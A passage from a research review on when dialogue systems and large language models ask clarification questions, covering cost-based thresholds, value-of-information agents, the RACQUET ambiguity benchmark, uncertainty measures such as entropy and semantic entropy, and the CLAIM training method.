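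The Decider was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on clarification requests of every kind. Most of them had nothing to do with size, so it isn't surprising that it did no better than chance at deciding when to ask about size. Testoni and Fernández defend the comparison by arguing that the Decider will ask whenever a person would have asked about size, even if it also asks needlessly. That would be true of a perfect Decider, but this one had an average precision of only about 0.35. A network trained only on size requests would be a fairer comparison, though it would have only about 1,400 examples to learn from.

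People do seem to benefit from asking for clarification. In games with at least one request, Madureira and Schlangen found that the similarity score rose by 0.53 in the round after a request and by 0.44 in other rounds.

### The cost of asking

Asking and answering questions both take effort. Madureira and Schlangen suggest that a Drawer should ask only when the information is worth more than the effort of getting it, and that a Teller may reasonably leave out details if answering a question later is less work. QDrawer accounts for effort only through its threshold, which sets roughly how many questions it asks. The threshold is the same for a tree that fills half the scene and a ball in the corner. Testoni and Fernández acknowledge that effort needs to be treated in more detail.

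Researchers had worked on this problem long before. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, objected that the fixed confidence thresholds in spoken dialogue systems considered only uncertainty, and worked out thresholds from costs instead. The system in question guided pedestrians through a virtual city. It had to decide whether to accept what it thought the user had said, repeat it back in passing, ask for confirmation, or reject it. Skantze measured every cost in syllables, because the total number of syllables was the best predictor of how satisfied users were. If p is the probability that the system heard correctly, then

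cost of accepting = (1 − p) × syllables lost to a misunderstanding

cost of asking = p × (syllables to confirm + 0.33 × syllables to recover the information) + (1 − p) × syllables to correct

The 0.33 accounts for users failing to confirm a correct guess a third of the time. A mistake about the user's destination added about 262 syllables to the dialogue. With Skantze's figures, the system should ask for confirmation of a destination unless it is about 96% sure. For "I can see a mailbox", which narrows down the user's position a great deal, the threshold drops to about 76%. For "I can see a two storey building", which says little about where the user is, the system should never ask. A single threshold could not produce all three results. However, Skantze did not test the method in a working system, and the syllable counts came from dialogues that used hand-set thresholds, so they would change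 once the system behaved differently.

### How people weigh uncertainty and cost

Tsvilodub and colleagues built a similar trade-off into a model of human behaviour in *Act or Clarify?*. In their model, the chance that someone asks depends on expected regret, the average loss from acting without full information:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^−τ(R − c))

Here R is the expected regret of the best available reply, c is the regret at which asking and not asking are equally likely, and τ sets how sharply the probability of asking rises around c. Someone who doesn't ask chooses among the replies, favouring those with the highest expected value.

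In the bartender experiment, the customer may want a cocktail or a soft drink. Listing only one kind is worth 1 if it is the right kind and 0 if it isn't. Listing everything always works but takes effort, so it is worth 1 − δ. If the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind is ε, listing only the likelier kind has an expected regret of ε, and listing everything has an expected regret of δ. R is the smaller of the two. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated ε, δ, τ and c from the participants' choices. Putting the average estimates (τ = 3.60 and c = 0.18) into the formula gives these predictions:

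| Situation | ε | δ | R | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference unknown, eight drinks | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Preference fairly clear, eight drinks | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Preference unknown, four drinks | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Preference fairly clear, four drinks | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

The model reproduces the difference between long and short lists, because with four drinks the bartender can list them all. A rule with a fixed uncertainty threshold, like QDrawer's, would treat both kinds of list alike.

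The formula fits less well at the extremes. With no regret, it still predicts that people ask about a third of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared the model with versions that set either ε or δ to zero, and both predicted people's choices worse. But setting either to zero makes R zero in every situation, so those versions can't predict any difference in how often people ask. The full model could easily outperform them, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the theory than the pattern in people's choices.

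The experiment with instructions, such as fetching a pot from a cabinet, supports only part of the theory. It gives little evidence for the prediction that uncertainty should matter more when mistakes are serious. Going from no uncertainty to some raised the rating for asking by 21 points out of 100 when mistakes were serious and by 19 when they were not, a difference well within the margin of error. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not fit the model to this experiment, partly because it is hard to measure a long-winded answer and a broken door on the same scale. They also never varied the drawbacks of asking, such as the delay or the risk of looking incompetent.

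### Agents that count the cost

Several recent systems apply the same reasoning to agents built on large language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the agent imagine the possible answers to a question and estimate how much better it could then act. It asks only if

expected value after the answer − expected value of acting now > cost of the question

They tested this on a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and making the right medical diagnosis earned 10. With a small penalty per question, the agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they found. A single threshold leads to too many questions about animals or too few about diagnoses. Over four tasks and a range of penalties, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 cases. It still depends on the language model's own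 probabilities, so poor calibration would harm its decisions, as it would QDrawer's.

How much harm a mistake does also depends on how easily someone can fix it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that considers whether the user might correct it after it acts. In a household planning task with simulated users, the agent satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task where corrections were easy, it often found that asking had no advantage over answering and waiting to be corrected. Corrections are easy in CoDraw too, but QDrawer's tests left them out because a recorded Teller can't react to what QDrawer has drawn.

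A question may also be a greater burden when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on separate tasks but share one person's attention. If an agent searches for the missing information itself, the person is free to help with another task. Asking straight away can become more attractive if the agent has other work to do while it waits for an answer. The right time to ask therefore depends partly on the person's and the agent's other work, which the agent's uncertainty about a single instruction doesn't measure.

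## Do large language models ask when they are uncertain?

QDrawer could ask about size only because its designers wrote the question templates and the rule for using them. A large language model can ask without either, since it generates questions as it does any other text. *RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) tested whether such models ask for clarification when a question about an image could refer to several things.

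### Ambiguous questions about images

RACQUET contains 740 ambiguous questions in two parts. The larger part has 500 questions about 373 photographs of everyday scenes. A typical question is "What color is the bus?", about a photograph of three buses. One of the researchers wrote the questions, avoiding objects that clearly stood out from others of the same kind and objects in groups of more than ten.

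Such a question has several reasonable answers, so Testoni and colleagues divided responses into three classes. An explicit response acknowledges the ambiguity, either by asking which bus the user means or by describing several buses. An implicit response describes one bus but identifies it ("The bus in the middle is blue"), which gives the user a chance to notice a misunderstanding. A high-risk response describes one bus without saying which one ("The bus is red"). A language model classified the responses, and in a sample its labels matched human annotators' labels almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.94).

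Four people each answered 25 of the questions. Of their 100 answers, 91 were explicit. About half of these were questions, and half described several things. GPT-4o, the best of the models, gave explicit responses 43.3% of the time and almost never asked a question. Molmo 7B-D, a small open model, gave the fewest high-risk responses (17.1%), while LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat gave them more than 79% of the time. These scores are for models available in 2024 and don't show how current models would do.

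The comparison favours people a little, because their instructions warned that some questions might be hard to understand without context and that the conversation could continue, whereas the models saw only the question. Even with this warning, people didn't query the 25 clear questions, and always described the one thing each question was about. When Testoni and colleagues gave three of the models a similar hint, a sentence inviting them to say if they needed more information, GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, LLaVA gave more explicit responses. Molmo gave fewer, and nearly all its responses were still descriptions.

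When these models described only one thing, they chose the largest or most central candidate about 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random choice. They may have treated small differences in size or position as a clue to what the user meant, which people rarely did.

Testoni and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. About 69% of GPT-4o's responses then mentioned several candidates somewhere, but the models' final answers rarely did. Molmo's final answers did so most often, at only 16.1%. Mentioning several candidates doesn't always mean recognising that the question is ambiguous, but one GPT-4o response did recognise it. The response listed three airplanes with their tail colours, noted that the question did not specify which one, and then gave the colour of the middle one.

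### Stereotyped guesses

The other 240 questions test how models respond when they have almost nothing to base a guess on. Testoni and colleagues generated 45 images, each showing two people who differ in gender, ethnicity or disability, and asked questions such as "What is the heroic person wearing?" Nothing in the image shows which person is heroic. GPT-4o, LLaVA-34B and Molmo mostly described one person, usually the one who fitted a stereotype, such as the wheelchair user for "heroic". Only Molmo gave nearly equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, and only for gender.

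The adjective seems to cause this. When the question about the same images was just "What is the person wearing?", GPT-4o and Molmo gave explicit responses in all but one case. They could therefore detect that there were two people, but they picked one when the question included an adjective such as "heroic". Testoni and colleagues collected no human answers for this part, so it is unclear how often people would make the same assumption.

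### Noticing an ambiguity and asking about it

RACQUET uses human answers as the standard for models, although Testoni and Fernández had argued that human questions make poor training data. These positions are compatible because noticing an ambiguity is different from choosing to ask about it. People in RACQUET nearly always noticed the ambiguity but were split on whether to ask. If the scoring had counted only clarifying questions, people would have scored about 45% and the models close to zero.

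CoDraw records only the questions people asked, not the ambiguities they noticed. The two datasets also differ in what people can do instead of asking. In RACQUET, someone who isn't sure which bus a question is about can give the colours of all three, but a Drawer in CoDraw can't draw one tree in two sizes. RACQUET's human answers are therefore good evidence that people can notice these ambiguities, but they provide little evidence about when a system should ask.

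### What people and models ask about

Madge and colleagues compared people and language models at the same points in the Minecraft building dialogues. They gave the models each conversation up to that point and let them reply. They chose 400 points where a person had asked for clarification or confirmation, and 40 that contained an ambiguous reference.

Sixteen of the ambiguous references were to objects or places in the scene. People asked about none of these, but Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, asked a relevant question about five. In another dialogue, an architect wanted a block on each side of "the previous one". The human builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work, while a model asked which of two interpretations was right.

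People mostly asked about the task, for example when an instruction left out a colour or an orientation. Unlike the models, they also asked whether to repeat a pattern on the other side, or checked their work after building. Madge and colleagues conclude that people ask more about the task and models more about ambiguous references, but their counts for references are very small, from zero to five per model. They give no counts of the models' questions about the task, and in their examples the models asked about missing colours and orientations much as people did.

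Their prompt also required the models to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, which probably helps explain why they asked so often, between 276 and 383 times each. Madge and colleagues think reasoning also makes models ask more, but the evidence is mixed. Llama 2 asked 276 questions normally, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when also shown a worked example. That example included a clarification question, which the model may have imitated. Llama 3.2 3B, which they count as a reasoning model, asked only 278.

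### Does asking follow the model's own uncertainty?

These comparisons don't measure how uncertain the models were. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) measured this with a game in which a speaker describes one of three grids of coloured squares and a listener picks the grid that fits. The models played the listener, using descriptions from games between people. Each model first chose five times per round without being able to ask questions. The researchers took its most common choice as its answer, and the share of the five choices that matched it as its confidence. They then repeated the rounds, telling the models to ask a question when uncertain.

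GPT-5-mini asked for clarification in 13% of about 480 rounds, and its questions were reasonably well placed. It asked in 6% of the easiest rounds and 17% of the others. Its earlier answers had been right 71% of the time in the rounds where it asked, compared with 91% overall. By that measure, most of its questions were unnecessary, and it asked in a little under half of the rounds it would have got wrong.

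The other two models did worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never asked, although it picked the right grid only 53% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in 24% of rounds, but those rounds were no harder for it than the rest. Its earlier answers had been right in 78% of the rounds where it asked and 77% of rounds overall. Across the full dataset of nearly 12,000 rounds, its accuracy was lower where it asked, as expected (63% compared with 71%).

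One of the researchers then answered the larger model's 116 questions and judged only 42% of them relevant to the task. When the model was given the answers, its accuracy in those rounds fell from 78% to 74%, a difference of four rounds, while its confidence rose slightly. QDrawer had learned to use answers during training, and the larger model may have needed to do the same.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 from April 2026. In their puzzle task, a human Helper sees a target pattern and tells an AI Worker which of 24 pieces to place. The Helper can't see the available pieces, so "the pink spiral piece" may fit two of them. Each model replied to single turns from recorded games. In a separate request, it gave a probability for each of the 24 pieces, and the researchers calculated the entropy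 of these probabilities.

The probabilities GPT-4.1 stated were much better calibrated than the ones it assigned to the piece number as it wrote its answer. The model was right 53% of the time. Its stated probabilities averaged 55%, while the probabilities it assigned to the number of the chosen piece averaged 97%. But the stated probabilities were hardly any better at separating right placements from wrong ones.

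| Results with images | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a clarification question | 3.5% | 16.7% | 6.2% |
| Wrong piece, when the model placed one | 47.1% | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Correlation between entropy and not placing a piece | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Chance that entropy is higher for a wrong placement than a right one | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The models asked more as their stated uncertainty rose, but the relation was weak. The correlations count every turn without a placement as a question, though some were not. GPT-5.5 placed the wrong piece a third of the time and asked on only 6% of turns, so it could have asked much more. But entropy would be a poor guide to when to ask. Across the three models, a rule that flagged every turn with above-median entropy would catch 57–68% of the wrong placements but also flag 41–48% of the right ones.

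Entropy rose much more when instructions were vague than when pieces looked alike. Poelitz and colleagues rewrote instructions in steps, from a full description with the piece's number down to "Place the next piece." Each step lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points and raised entropy by 0.3 to 0.5, where the maximum for 24 pieces is about 3.2 (using natural logarithms). When they instead added pieces that looked like the target, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points per step, but entropy rose by only about 0.06.

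When the board held similar pieces, the models tended to move probability from the right piece to a single wrong one rather than spread it over the similar pieces. The most probable piece changed on 38% of these turns, usually to one of the similar pieces, and the model was almost as confident in the new choice. A threshold rule like QDrawer's would therefore catch many vague instructions but miss many cases of referential ambiguity.

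### When the warning is in the wrong place

Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether people benefit when a model admits uncertainty. They showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle task and asked them whether they would accept each placement. Participants could see the target, but in the four versions below they could not see the Worker's board.

| The Worker's message | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
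|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and doubt expressed on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and doubt expressed when entropy was high | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones. A description of the placement helped a lot on its own, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers used the right answers to attach them only to wrong placements. When the researchers instead used entropy to choose which placements got an expression of doubt, people also rejected many correct ones.

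This was a hard test for entropy, because on the turns studied the model's stated probabilities were no better than chance at distinguishing when it was right from when it was wrong, though they did better over the whole set of games. The result shows the harm a badly placed warning can do, but a fairer test would use turns on which entropy is informative. Participants only judged recordings, so the study doesn't measure how well a conversation would recover after a real question.

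### Measuring uncertainty in free text

The two games have a short list of options, three grids or 24 pieces, so a probability for each is enough to calculate entropy. There is no such list when a model answers in free text, because the number of possible answers is enormous and many of them mean the same thing. The probabilities of individual words don't solve this, because they partly reflect a choice of wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even when it is certain of the city.

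A common solution, called semantic entropy, is to collect several answers, group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy over the groups. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) used this idea to train a model to ask for clarification. Five different language models each answered a query such as "Recommend some coffee shops", and a program grouped the answers by similarity of meaning. The entropy calculation uses natural logarithms and treats each group's share of the answers as its probability.

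The entropy is 0 if all five answers agree, about 0.50 if one differs from the other four, 0.67 for a three-two split, and 1.61 if all five differ. Yang and colleagues count a query as needing clarification if the entropy is at least 0.45. Since the smallest possible disagreement gives 0.50, this means a query counts as needing clarification whenever the five models are not unanimous.

Another language model separately judges whether the query lacks essential information. If the two signals conflict, as they did for 52% of the training examples, a further model decides. For queries that need clarification, the system writes three candidate questions with simulated user answers. The five models then answer the query again with each new piece of information, and the system keeps the question that lowers the entropy most.

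Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 such examples to train Llama 3.1 8B, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The trained model decides in a single pass whether to ask, without calculating entropy. The table shows how often different versions made the right decision on three test sets. The first row is the share of queries that need clarification, which is also the score a system would get by always asking.

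| Version | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asking | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without the training | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| Imitation, with entropy as the only signal | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Imitation, with the model's judgement as the only signal | 73.4% | 76.9% | 51.4% |
| Imitation, with both signals | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| Both signals and reinforcement learning (CLAIM) | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

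Combining the signals clearly helped, as entropy alone did no better than chance on CLAMBER. But on IN3, where nearly all queries need clarification, the full system scored slightly below a policy of always asking. Choosing questions by how much they lowered entropy raised the share of questions about the right missing detail from 43% to 55% on ClariLM-test.

Unlike QDrawer, CLAIM learns from disagreement among other models. Yang and colleagues also tried taking repeated answers from one model, but this flagged only 34% of the queries in IN3 as needing clarification, compared with 73% for five different models. One model often gives the same reading of a query every time, much as the Workers in the puzzle task settled on one look-alike. On the other two test sets, however, the five models flagged too many queries. They may disagree because their knowledge differs, and asking the user a question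 won't help if the query was clear and some of the models got the answer wrong.

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared ways of estimating uncertainty on 1,810 clinical questions. Semantic entropy was the most reliable overall, although it needed ten answers per question. Its reliability varied with the medical specialty and the type of question, and the most accurate model was not always the best calibrated.
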